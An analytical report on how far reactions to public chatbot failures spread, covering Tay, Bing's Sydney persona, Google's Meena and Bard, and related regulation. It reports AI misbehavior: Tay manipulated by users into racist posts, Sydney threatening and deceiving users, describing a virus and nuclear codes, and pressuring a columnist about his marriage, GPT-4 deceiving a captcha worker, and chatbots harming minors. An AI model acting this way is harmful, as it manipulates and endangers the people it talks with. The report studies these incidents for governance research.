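# How far reactions to AI chatbot misbehavior have spread, from Tay to Grok

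## The question, and how to tell a narrow reaction from a broad one

Since 2016, several AI chatbots have misbehaved in public. One posted racist abuse, another threatened its users, and another praised Hitler. The reaction may be narrow, with only the company responsible changing its product, or broad, with rival companies changing theirs too or legislators writing rules for all chatbot makers. The question is whether people respond to one AI's misbehavior by restricting that AI or AI in general.

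Other industries have seen both narrow and broad reactions. In 2015 US regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests, and American buyers turned away from other German cars too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study that draws on older scandals, cites an estimate that the other German carmakers lost 34.6% of a year's US sales to reputational damage, or 23.5% after allowing for customers they gained from Volkswagen. By contrast, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, regulators grounded only that model. The 737's share of combined deliveries with its Airbus rival fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020, and had recovered only to 31% by 2024. Part of the fall occurred because Boeing could hardly deliver grounded planes, but these figures show no sign that Airbus shared the blame.

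If people react to AI as American buyers reacted to German cars, one developer's mistakes will also hurt more careful developers and their AI systems. Some think this shared fate gives misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend) a reason to side with one another, though Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubts that uniting against humans would be their obvious strategy.

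### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Recent ones run on a large language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. A chatbot's behavior also depends on what developers do with the model. They usually fine-tune it first, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it tends to answer in a certain way. They also write a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that users normally never see. Most developers also run safety filters, separate programs that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes as screening the model's input and output for harmful content.

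Developers can change some of these parts much faster than others. An engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while fine-tuning takes longer and can have side effects. But all of these parts usually belong to one company. Rewriting a system prompt leaves competitors' products unchanged, so the quickest remedy for a misbehaving chatbot is also one of the narrowest.

### Who reacted, and whom the reaction bound

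In this comparison, an incident is a publicly reported episode in which an AI system, in use or under test, behaved in a way its developer says it did not want. Sidhu and colleagues show that other definitions differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, requires actual harm. The EU's AI Act covers only a "serious incident", such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident", which can include a model deceiving its developer even if nobody is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

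A chatbot that posts slurs for an afternoon easily fits the database's definition. Lawyers could argue over whether it meets the European definition, and it would not meet the Californian one. Counting embarrassing episodes alongside dangerous ones therefore requires a looser definition. The drawback is that this definition depends on the developer's word, so it excludes any episode in which the company defends what its system did.

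For each incident, we need to establish who reacted and whom the reaction bound. The reaction may come from the developer, rival developers, authorities such as regulators, courts and legislatures, or investors and the public. It may bind one model, one company or all companies. A reaction is narrow if it changes or binds only the model or company involved, and broad if other developers also change or are bound, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it.

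A government's reaction can be limited to one company, and companies can voluntarily adopt restrictions that cover much of an industry. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents by type and, in part, by who acted, and its examples include both cases. After a 2023 data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the developer, to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report within 20 days what it had done. The order was legally binding but applied only to OpenAI, which blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. In 2020, several technology companies announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition systems to police. No law required them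 to, but the restriction covered a good part of an industry.

The time lag belongs with these two answers because some reactions take much longer than others. A developer can switch off a chatbot the same day, but a rival needs weeks or months to retrain a model, and a statute often takes years. In the first two weeks, nearly every reaction will look narrow because only the developer has had time to act. Collections of incidents tend to miss later reactions too. Popchanovska and colleagues represent each incident by only the first article linked to it in the database, and an article from the week of a scandal cannot mention a law that passes two years later. But after two years there have been many other incidents, and it becomes hard to say which of them a law responds to.

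### Documented links

Suppose a chatbot made by a company called Alder insults its customers on a Monday, and on Thursday a rival, Birch, releases a stricter filter for abusive language. The timing alone doesn't show a broad reaction, because Birch might have released the filter that day anyway. It may have scheduled the release back in the spring, a large customer may have asked for it, or both firms may be preparing for the same new law. AI companies change their products so often that some rival will have altered something within a week of almost any incident.

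Now suppose Birch's head of safety writes that the company brought the filter forward because of what happened at Alder. That is a documented link, meaning a statement by the reacting party that the incident was a reason for what it did. Without one, the only evidence that the incident prompted the reaction is that the two happened close together in time.

Popchanovska and colleagues ran into this problem on a large scale when they used a language model to extract reactions from 9,705 incident entries. Their first instructions led the model to include preventive measures and general company policies that had no clear causal connection to the incident, so they had to rewrite the instructions twice. The final version admitted only steps that somebody took after the incident to respond to it. In a check of 375 extracted statements, 86.7% were faithful to the source article. This is decent evidence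 that the model usually reported the articles correctly, but the researchers did not try to verify whether the companies did what they had announced.

Documented links can make a reaction look narrower or broader than it was. A rival company has little to gain from announcing that a competitor's failure made it recheck its own system, and its most likely responses (retraining, extra testing, a change in monitoring) are ones that Popchanovska and colleagues list as seldom public. Broad reactions among rivals are therefore probably more common than the record suggests, though no one knows by how much. A legislator, by contrast, has good reason to cite a famous incident in support of a bill drafted long before it. Such a link shows that the incident was useful as an argument, but leaves open whether the bill would have passed anyway. The facial recognition moratoria of 2020 are also hard to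 interpret, because they came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and faults in the software can have been at most part of the companies' reason for acting.

### Shared blame and shared faults

Even when Birch says it acted because of Alder, it may have had either of two different motives. It may fear that customers will lump the two companies together, or its engineers may have typed the same provocations into their own chatbot and received the same insults.

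Fear of blame is one kind of correlated reaction, a human response that makes people more likely to restrict other AIs when one AI misbehaves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an economic explanation. Customers know the reputation of an industry or firm better than the quality of a single product, so a company that skimps on precautions can benefit from its competitors' good reputation and can also damage it. There may also be a psychological explanation, as *The AI Double Standard* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that one AI's immoral act changes how people judge all AIs.

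Correlated faults are defects that several developers' systems share because the developers build or test them alike. Forecasts need to distinguish rules that spread because of these faults from rules that spread because of blame. Rules that spread because of blame also affect sound systems. If the defect really is widespread, the rules respond to a fault in each affected system, and a developer who built differently might avoid them.

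There is good evidence that language models share faults, at least minor ones such as wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three rival developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions about future events. It suggests this is because the developers train on much the same internet text, use similar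 human feedback and build on similar architectures.

How alarming such numbers are depends on what one compares them with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even two models with nothing in common would both give them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) partly corrected for this by using other models' errors to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. They measured how different 38 models were by how poorly their answers to the same chat prompts compressed together as computer files. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks.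 The association is modest (an average partial correlation of −0.216), but it suggests that the overlap comes partly from the models, not only from the questions.

Making the same mistakes on an exam is very different from sharing a tendency to praise Hitler. Evan Hubinger and a critic had already debated whether systems from different developers would share the second kind of fault, in the comments on his post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. The critic expected future systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, and thought that whether a system does what people want depends a good deal on the fine-tuning. The critic still expected systems to end up alike in this respect, but because people would work to align them, not because they shared algorithms. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because the training that produces a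 general system would be much the same everywhere. For chatbots, the answer probably depends on the source of the fault. A fault that comes from text all developers train on is likely to appear in other companies' chatbots. A badly worded system prompt is one company's own problem, and a rival that reacts to it is more likely to be worried about its own reputation.

### Which incidents get remembered

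Four chatbot episodes are the obvious ones to compare: Tay, a Microsoft bot that turned to racist abuse on Twitter in 2016; Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023; the historically absurd images of people that Google's Gemini produced in 2024; and the extremist posts of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025. In each case, a large company's chatbot publicly did something the company then disowned, and enough people wrote about it that the reactions can be traced. Some later cases that drew wider reactions are included for contrast: sexualised images, chatbots that harmed teenagers, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

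But these incidents are famous because people reacted to them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. Their example of an incident that passes easily is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and whose maker issues a public statement, which very nearly describes the four cases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that databases built on news stories favor novel and emotive incidents and probably miss more technical misbehavior.

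Geography and language also affect how far a reaction spreads. Yandex, a Russian technology company, released a chatbot that gave racist and pro-violence replies, much as Tay had, but few English-speaking readers will have heard of it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions it in a review of all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged a response for only 48 of them. Most of the tagged items were reactions by other people or remarks a company made when a journalist asked. The few official statements included those on Tay and Gemini, so two of the four familiar cases are unusual even among recorded incidents because the company issued an official statement.

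A rate calculated from the famous cases would therefore be unreliable. If one of the four had led to rules for the whole industry, that would not mean a quarter of chatbot failures do, because the count leaves out the failures nobody noticed, most of which presumably led to nothing. The contrast cases are even more skewed because they were chosen for how broad the reaction was. They are useful for seeing how a broad reaction comes about, who starts it and how long it takes, but nearly useless for estimating how often one occurs.

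## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. The company had designed it to sound like a 19-year-old American woman and to entertain people aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each user, and that it would get smarter the more people talked to it.

Within hours, users discovered they could influence Tay's posts, and some deliberately sent it racist and other offensive messages. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) lists some of the results. Tay called feminism a cancer, blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks and captioned a photograph of a Nazi leader "swag alert". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that it was made up. Many of the worst posts were copies of users' words, because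 Tay would comply when told to "repeat after me". The Holocaust answer was not a copy, so the repeat function can't have been the only problem.

Microsoft deleted many of the posts and took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. Some users wanted fewer restrictions on Tay. Under the tag #JusticeForTay, they called on Microsoft to stop editing the bot's tweets and to undo the changes it had made.

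### Microsoft's account

In its first statements, Microsoft mostly blamed the users. In one, which Snopes (2016) reproduced, it described Tay's replies as "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In another, which appears in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016), it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

Microsoft gave a fuller explanation on March 25 in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post by Peter Lee, its head of research. Lee apologized for the tweets. He too wrote of a coordinated attack "by a subset of people", but he also admitted that Microsoft had made a critical oversight and took full responsibility for not foreseeing such an attack. According to eWeek, the company had stress-tested Tay, filtered it and run user studies before the launch. Lee wrote that the attackers had exploited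 a specific vulnerability, but as the BBC's report *Tay* noted, he didn't explain what it was. Other companies could learn from the post that chatbots attract this sort of abuse, but not what to look for in their own systems.

Lee also compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. He wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and that its success had led Microsoft to wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". According to Santa Clara University's ethics blog, some journalists described XiaoIce as the "nicer" or "kinder" bot. The comparison is weak evidence that Twitter's users caused Tay's misbehavior, because China censors its social networks heavily and the two bots may have differed in other ways.

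Microsoft withdrew Tay but kept XiaoIce, the chatbot most closely related to it, in service, so the immediate reaction did not extend to all of the company's chatbots. XiaoIce was still running on the Chinese social network Weibo when Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested it for Google in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*.

### The accidental return, and Zo

Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay returned five days later, and Microsoft told reporters that it had "inadvertently activated" the bot on Twitter during testing, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). Tay posted about smoking marijuana in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. A second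 report by Fortune (2016) described how these tweets swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and never publicly relaunched Tay.

Microsoft still did not give up on chatbots. Within hours of the accident, at its annual developer conference, the company presented a plan to make talking to bots a standard way of using software. In December 2016 it released Tay's English-language successor, Zo, first on the messaging app Kik. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later said that Tay had greatly influenced how the company approached AI. His statement documents Tay's influence only on Microsoft's own conduct.

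Zo's record suggests that Microsoft had not solved the problem. Zo told a journalist that the Quran was violent. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which a researcher told Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo answered "Heck women:(". A bot that agrees with a user's prejudices is less likely to make headlines than one that makes prejudiced statements of its own, but agreement is arguably harder to prevent. Whether it is harmful depends on what the user has just said, so a list of forbidden words won't catch it.

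### Why no authority stepped in

No regulator or legislature appears to have acted in response to Tay. In 2016 neither the United States nor the European Union had a general law on AI, and the European Commission did not propose its AI Act until 2021. Some older laws might have applied, but none fitted well.

In the US, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most racist speech, including Holocaust denial. People Tay named could have sued for defamation, but public figures must prove that the speaker knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. That test is hard to apply to a program, or to a company that had not seen the tweet. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post, and would probably have protected Twitter. Microsoft might have invoked it for phrases that Tay repeated, but less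 plausibly for sentences Tay composed. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive or unfair practices, but it would have had to show that Microsoft had misled consumers or caused them substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid.

German law was stricter about the content. It criminalizes publicly denying the Holocaust in a way likely to disturb the peace, and Germans could read Tay's tweets. But the offense requires intent, and Microsoft had not intended the posts. Prosecutors might have had a better case against users who deliberately provoked the posts, if they could have identified those users.

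Any of these cases would have targeted one company or a few users. A lawsuit could still have affected other developers if a court had ruled on who is responsible for a chatbot's words. But Microsoft had already removed the bot and apologized, so there was little left for a regulator to order or a plaintiff to gain.

### The "Tay effect" in safety research

Tay's influence outside Microsoft is easiest to document among researchers. It took years to appear, likely in part because few companies in 2016 had a chatbot that could compose its own replies on any subject. By 2020 Google and Facebook both had one. These systems had learned from huge collections of online conversations, so they could pick up abusive language without anybody attacking them after launch. Whether or not they had the specific flaw Lee had in mind, they shared the more general fault of imitating bad examples.

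Researchers at Facebook studied the problem by staging attacks themselves. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people tried to write offensive messages that a filter would miss, and the researchers then retrained the filter on the messages that got through. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the method to chatbots. They paid people to goad several bots into unsafe replies and collected 5,784 conversations. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. The researchers used the conversations to train a filter that takes the preceding messages into account. The work came after Tay and closely resembles what happened to it, but the paper's introduction mentions only attacks on deployed models in general and names no incident, so it doesn't show that Tay prompted the work.

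A year later two of the same researchers, Emily Dinan and Y-Lan Boureau, did name Tay. With colleagues inside and outside Facebook, they sorted the dangers of chatbots into three kinds:

- In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", the chatbot produces harmful content itself.
- In the "Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", named after a chatbot of the 1960s that turned users' statements back on them, it goes along with harmful things that a user has said.
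- In the "Impostor effect", it gives unsafe advice where safety is at stake, for instance about mixing painkillers and alcohol.

Dinan and colleagues also published tests that developers could run before deciding whether to release a model. The tests can reveal particular faults but can't prove that a model has none.

The link is documented, since Dinan and colleagues present Tay as the standard example of a danger their tests are meant to catch. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) also cites Tay's recall when introducing a new collection of unsafe dialogues, and the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls Tay one of the first and best-known cases of a chatbot instigating harm. It is less clear how much Tay caused, because Dinan and colleagues also give the proposed European law and growing public attention as reasons for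 urgency. They would quite possibly have built much the same tests without Tay and given the first effect a different name.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Among Microsoft's rivals, Google's behavior looks most like a reaction to Tay. Around 2018 one of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas, began work on a chatbot called Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers whether chatbots' replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Averaged over the two measures, Meena scored 79%, humans 86%, and the best of the rival chatbots 56%. Although Meena had a filter for sensitive or toxic replies, Google did not release it to the public. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced the results in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They did not mention Tay, and wrote that Google was not releasing a demo for the time being because of challenges related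 to "safety and bias".

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from 2023, reports that some Google employees worried about the risks of chatbots after what had happened to Tay. But it does not attribute Google's decision not to release its chatbot Meena to that worry. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, Google's leaders refused to release it because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018 after controversies of its own, when employees protested against its work on a military drone project and the public objected to a demonstration of an AI that telephoned businesses without disclosing that it was a bot.

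Google later renamed the chatbot LaMDA. For *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues had crowd workers hold 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them deliberate attempts to make it break its safety rules. They then trained it to rate its own draft replies and discarded those with poor safety ratings. The main text doesn't name Tay, but on the safety problems of chatbots it cites the paper in which Dinan and colleagues coined the term "Tay effect". The citation shows that Google's researchers knew the literature in which Tay was the standard example, but not that Tay persuaded executives to hold LaMDA back.

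The executives gave other reasons. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". They worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong, which was not Tay's problem. Google also had a profitable search business to protect. The decisions on Meena and LaMDA are linked to Tay only by timing, although the employees' reported worries make some influence plausible.

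*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, makes the broader claim that technology giants had been "skittish" since public debacles like Tay. This is the reporters' judgement, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, fits it only partly. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that Meta had made its chatbot BlenderBot boring by being too careful. But when BlenderBot made racist comments in August 2022, Meta defended it and left it online. Three months later it did withdraw another system, Galactica, after three days of criticism, mainly over inaccurate summaries of scientific research.

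Whatever its cause, the caution faded quickly once a competitor succeeded without it. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days. Google reportedly declared a "code red" and proposed a faster route through its safety reviews, and in February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, Bard. One Google employee told reporters that OpenAI could get away with more because people saw it as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. This is one person's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tay had discredited chatbots in general, since that would have hurt OpenAI too.

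Tay therefore drew a narrow reaction at first. Microsoft restricted one chatbot within a day, and no authority imposed binding rules on anyone. About five years later, researchers elsewhere explicitly responded to Tay, but only by offering tests that developers were free to ignore. If Tay also made Google slower to release its chatbots, that reaction was broad but voluntary, and Google abandoned it when waiting began to hurt its business.

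## Bing's Sydney persona, 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of users. The chatbot ran on a language model from OpenAI and could search the web before answering. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that month that Tay had forced the company to solve problems like Tay's so that it wouldn't repeat its mistakes. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which describes the chatbot's safeguards, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies from the model began in the late summer of 2022.

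Some early users got into arguments with Bing's chatbot. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes one exchange in which the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and that a recent film had therefore not come out yet. When the user corrected it, the chatbot called them wrong, confused and rude, and added, "You have not been a good user."

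The best-known conversation took place on the evening of February 14, when Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours. His column, which The Irish Times ran as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023), says he asked it about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he pressed further, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour, it said that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and that it was in love with him. It spent much of the next hour insisting that he didn't love his wife. When Roose changed the subject to garden rakes, it gave him sensible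 advice on buying one, then went back to saying it loved him.

Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Because he had asked about its dark desires, its answers are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would encounter. He had not asked for the declaration of love, though, which by his account came suddenly and continued however often he tried to stop it. The chatbot had no means of doing any of the things it described.

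### The complaint from India

Microsoft could have known about this behavior months earlier. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on the company's support forum that its chatbot Sydney had become rude after he compared it to a robot. When he warned that he might report it, the chatbot told him that nobody would believe him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found that another user had urged Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied but did not seem to know what the complaint was about, and asked whether it concerned Bing.

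Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, at first tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

It is unclear which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft said the Indian tests used "earlier models". But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* recounts an April 2026 New Yorker report that the company had also tested GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, on Indian users in 2022. Microsoft reportedly did so against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review such releases.

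Gupta's complaint drew no visible reaction for three months. Roose's column appeared on February 16, and Microsoft restricted the chatbot the next day. Gupta's post became news only after that, when a data visualization specialist came across it. His case fits the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe well. He noticed the fault and reported it, but the person who received the report didn't recognize it as a failure of an AI system.

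The comparison is imperfect because by February ChatGPT had made chatbots front-page news, people in more than 169 countries were testing the new Bing, and a large number of strange transcripts is harder to dismiss than a couple of forum posts. Still, the chatbot's replies were about equally hostile both times, so hostility alone was not enough to cause even a narrow reaction, and publicity seems to have made the difference.

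### Microsoft's turn caps

Microsoft first responded in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, writing that the trouble arose in chats of 15 or more questions. It said that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted users' tone. Microsoft thought most users would never encounter the problem. It considered adding a button to start afresh, and Scott told Roose that the company might experiment with shorter conversations.

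On Friday, February 17, Microsoft announced in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that it was limiting each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft justified the cap by saying that, in its own data, most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

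Microsoft began loosening the cap almost at once because many users wanted their long chats back. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported that by the following Tuesday the company had raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. The limits rose to ten and 120 on March 8, according to Digital Trends, and to 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Microsoft had meanwhile limited what the chatbot would discuss. By February 24, it was responding to questions about its feelings or about Sydney by saying it preferred not to continue the conversation.

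A turn cap helps because it keeps the conversation history short, so a strange tone seldom has time to build up. Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model that message along with the recent conversation, the system prompt and some search results, and the model writes a plausible continuation. In a long chat, the conversation makes up more and more of that input. After an hour of talk about secret desires, another confession is a plausible next reply, which it wouldn't be after a single question about rakes.

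But the cap leaves the model unchanged, including its tendency to mirror the user's tone. Someone who could steer the chatbot to the same point in five messages would presumably get the same sort of reply. In April 2023, Microsoft more or less conceded that the cap did not fix the underlying cause when it called the problem "conversational drift", listed the limit as its answer and said that it was still evaluating other approaches. An executive cited the engineers' steady progress when the company raised the cap in March, so they may also have found a deeper remedy, or they may simply have decided that the remaining risk was tolerable. Either way, Microsoft's measures changed only its own product.

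### Google's limit on Bard

A cap on the number of exchanges is easy to copy, and Google launched Bard with one on March 21, 2023. Hsiao and Collins (2023), writing for Google in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, said the cap was there "to try to keep interactions helpful and on topic" and did not mention Bing.

A reporter for MIT Technology Review gave Bing's odd replies as an example of how language models are more likely to misbehave the longer a conversation lasts. His article also appeared as SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023). Google would not tell him the limit on the length of Bard conversations, only that it would be low at first.

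No link is documented, but the circumstances are suggestive. Google, a direct competitor, adopted the same fairly unusual restriction less than five weeks after Microsoft did, and it very likely studied what had gone wrong at Bing. However, Google had been testing long conversations with LaMDA, the model behind Bard, for years, and could have discovered the problem on its own. It had also been embarrassed in February, when a promotional clip showed Bard getting a fact wrong and Google's market value fell by $100 billion overnight.

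If Google did react to Sydney, it was probably more because its own chatbot had the same fault than because people blamed Google too. Both companies' chatbots could become erratic in long chats, so a Google engineer would have had reason to want a cap on chat length even if the public had never heard of Sydney. Google's caution seems to have made Bard calmer. In a remark quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, one employee who had tried Bard called it "more dull" than its competitors. The employee knew of nobody who had got it to say anything unhinged.

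### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI was involved because Bing ran on its technology, and it also had its own chatbot to protect. On February 16, the day Roose's column appeared, it published a post called "How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?" *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) presents the post as part of a race by Microsoft and OpenAI to reassure the public.

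OpenAI gave a different reason for its post. It wrote that since ChatGPT's launch in November, users had shared outputs that they considered "politically biased, offensive, or otherwise objectionable". It explained how it trained the model and released some of the guidelines, last revised in December, for the people who rate the model's answers. Those guidelines told raters not to favor any political group, which has little to do with a chatbot trying to break up a marriage. The close timing also counts against a link, because OpenAI is unlikely to have planned, written and approved such a post in the two days after Roose's conversation.

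OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to addressing the subject in tweets around the same time. He called AI tools "somewhat broken", argued that companies should show them to the world early to get them right, and warned that "potentially scary ones" might not be far off. He also hinted at a need for regulation, but he announced no new restriction, and his argument supported continuing to release imperfect systems.

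### The call for a pause

On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed it.

If labs or governments had complied with the letter, this would have been a broad reaction by any standard, but it is unclear whether Sydney had much to do with it. The reason given in the letter is an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Sydney would have illustrated that last point well, but the organizers didn't use it as an example. Readers might still naturally connect the two, and Murray, writing for the University of California,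 mentions Bing's advances to Roose just before mentioning the letter.

The organizers' later explanations are more telling because they did cite incidents. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) mentions a drug-discovery model that researchers had turned to designing biochemical weapons, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a captcha, and a person who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave as reasons the models' growing power, disinformation, job losses and cuts to companies' ethics and safety staff. Neither mentioned Bing. Some signatories may well have had Sydney in mind, but only timing connects it to the organizers' decision, and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 eight days before the letter fits the timing better. No leading lab paused after the letter was published.

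### A senator's letter

The reaction most clearly linked to Sydney, a letter from a US senator, was also one of the least consequential. On March 21, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta about the risks of chatbots to children. Bennet (2023) cited Bing's declaration of love to Roose, its claim to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, and its threat to a professor: "I can hack you, I can expose you, I can ruin you."

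This is a documented link, though Bing was not his main example. He wrote more about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which had told researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He also mentioned an OpenAI model that had urged a test account to commit suicide. Bing, My AI and the OpenAI model cover three of the five companies. He cited no misbehavior by Google or Meta, only their plans to put similar technology into their products. The faults of other companies' chatbots helped prompt him to question these two, which is a small example of correlated reactions.

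Bennet only asked questions, however, and a single senator cannot compel a company to change its product. He asked what safety features the companies had for younger users, whether they had assessed the risks before release, how they audited their models, what data they kept and how many people worked on safety. He requested answers by April 28, and a few days after that deadline he told Axios (2023) that the replies he had just received varied widely.

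### The European negotiations

The European Union eventually passed binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many different tasks. Negotiations on the AI Act sped up in the weeks after Sydney. The proposal was already two years old, and The Japan Times (2023) found that its 108 pages mentioned the word "chatbot" only once. In February, systems that generate text or images still did not feature prominently in lawmakers' plans, but by mid-April members of the European Parliament were rushing to add them.

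The dates fit ChatGPT's influence at least as well as Sydney's, and the people involved talked about ChatGPT. The Japan Times attributes the rush to the explosion of interest since OpenAI released it. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, used ChatGPT as his example of general-purpose AI when he promised rules for such systems, according to Firstpost. The idea of regulating them was also older than Sydney. National governments had settled their position on December 6, 2022, two months before Microsoft launched the new Bing. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* explains that they wanted to let the European Commission write binding rules for general-purpose AI later, an approach Tudorache dismissed as kicking the can down the road.

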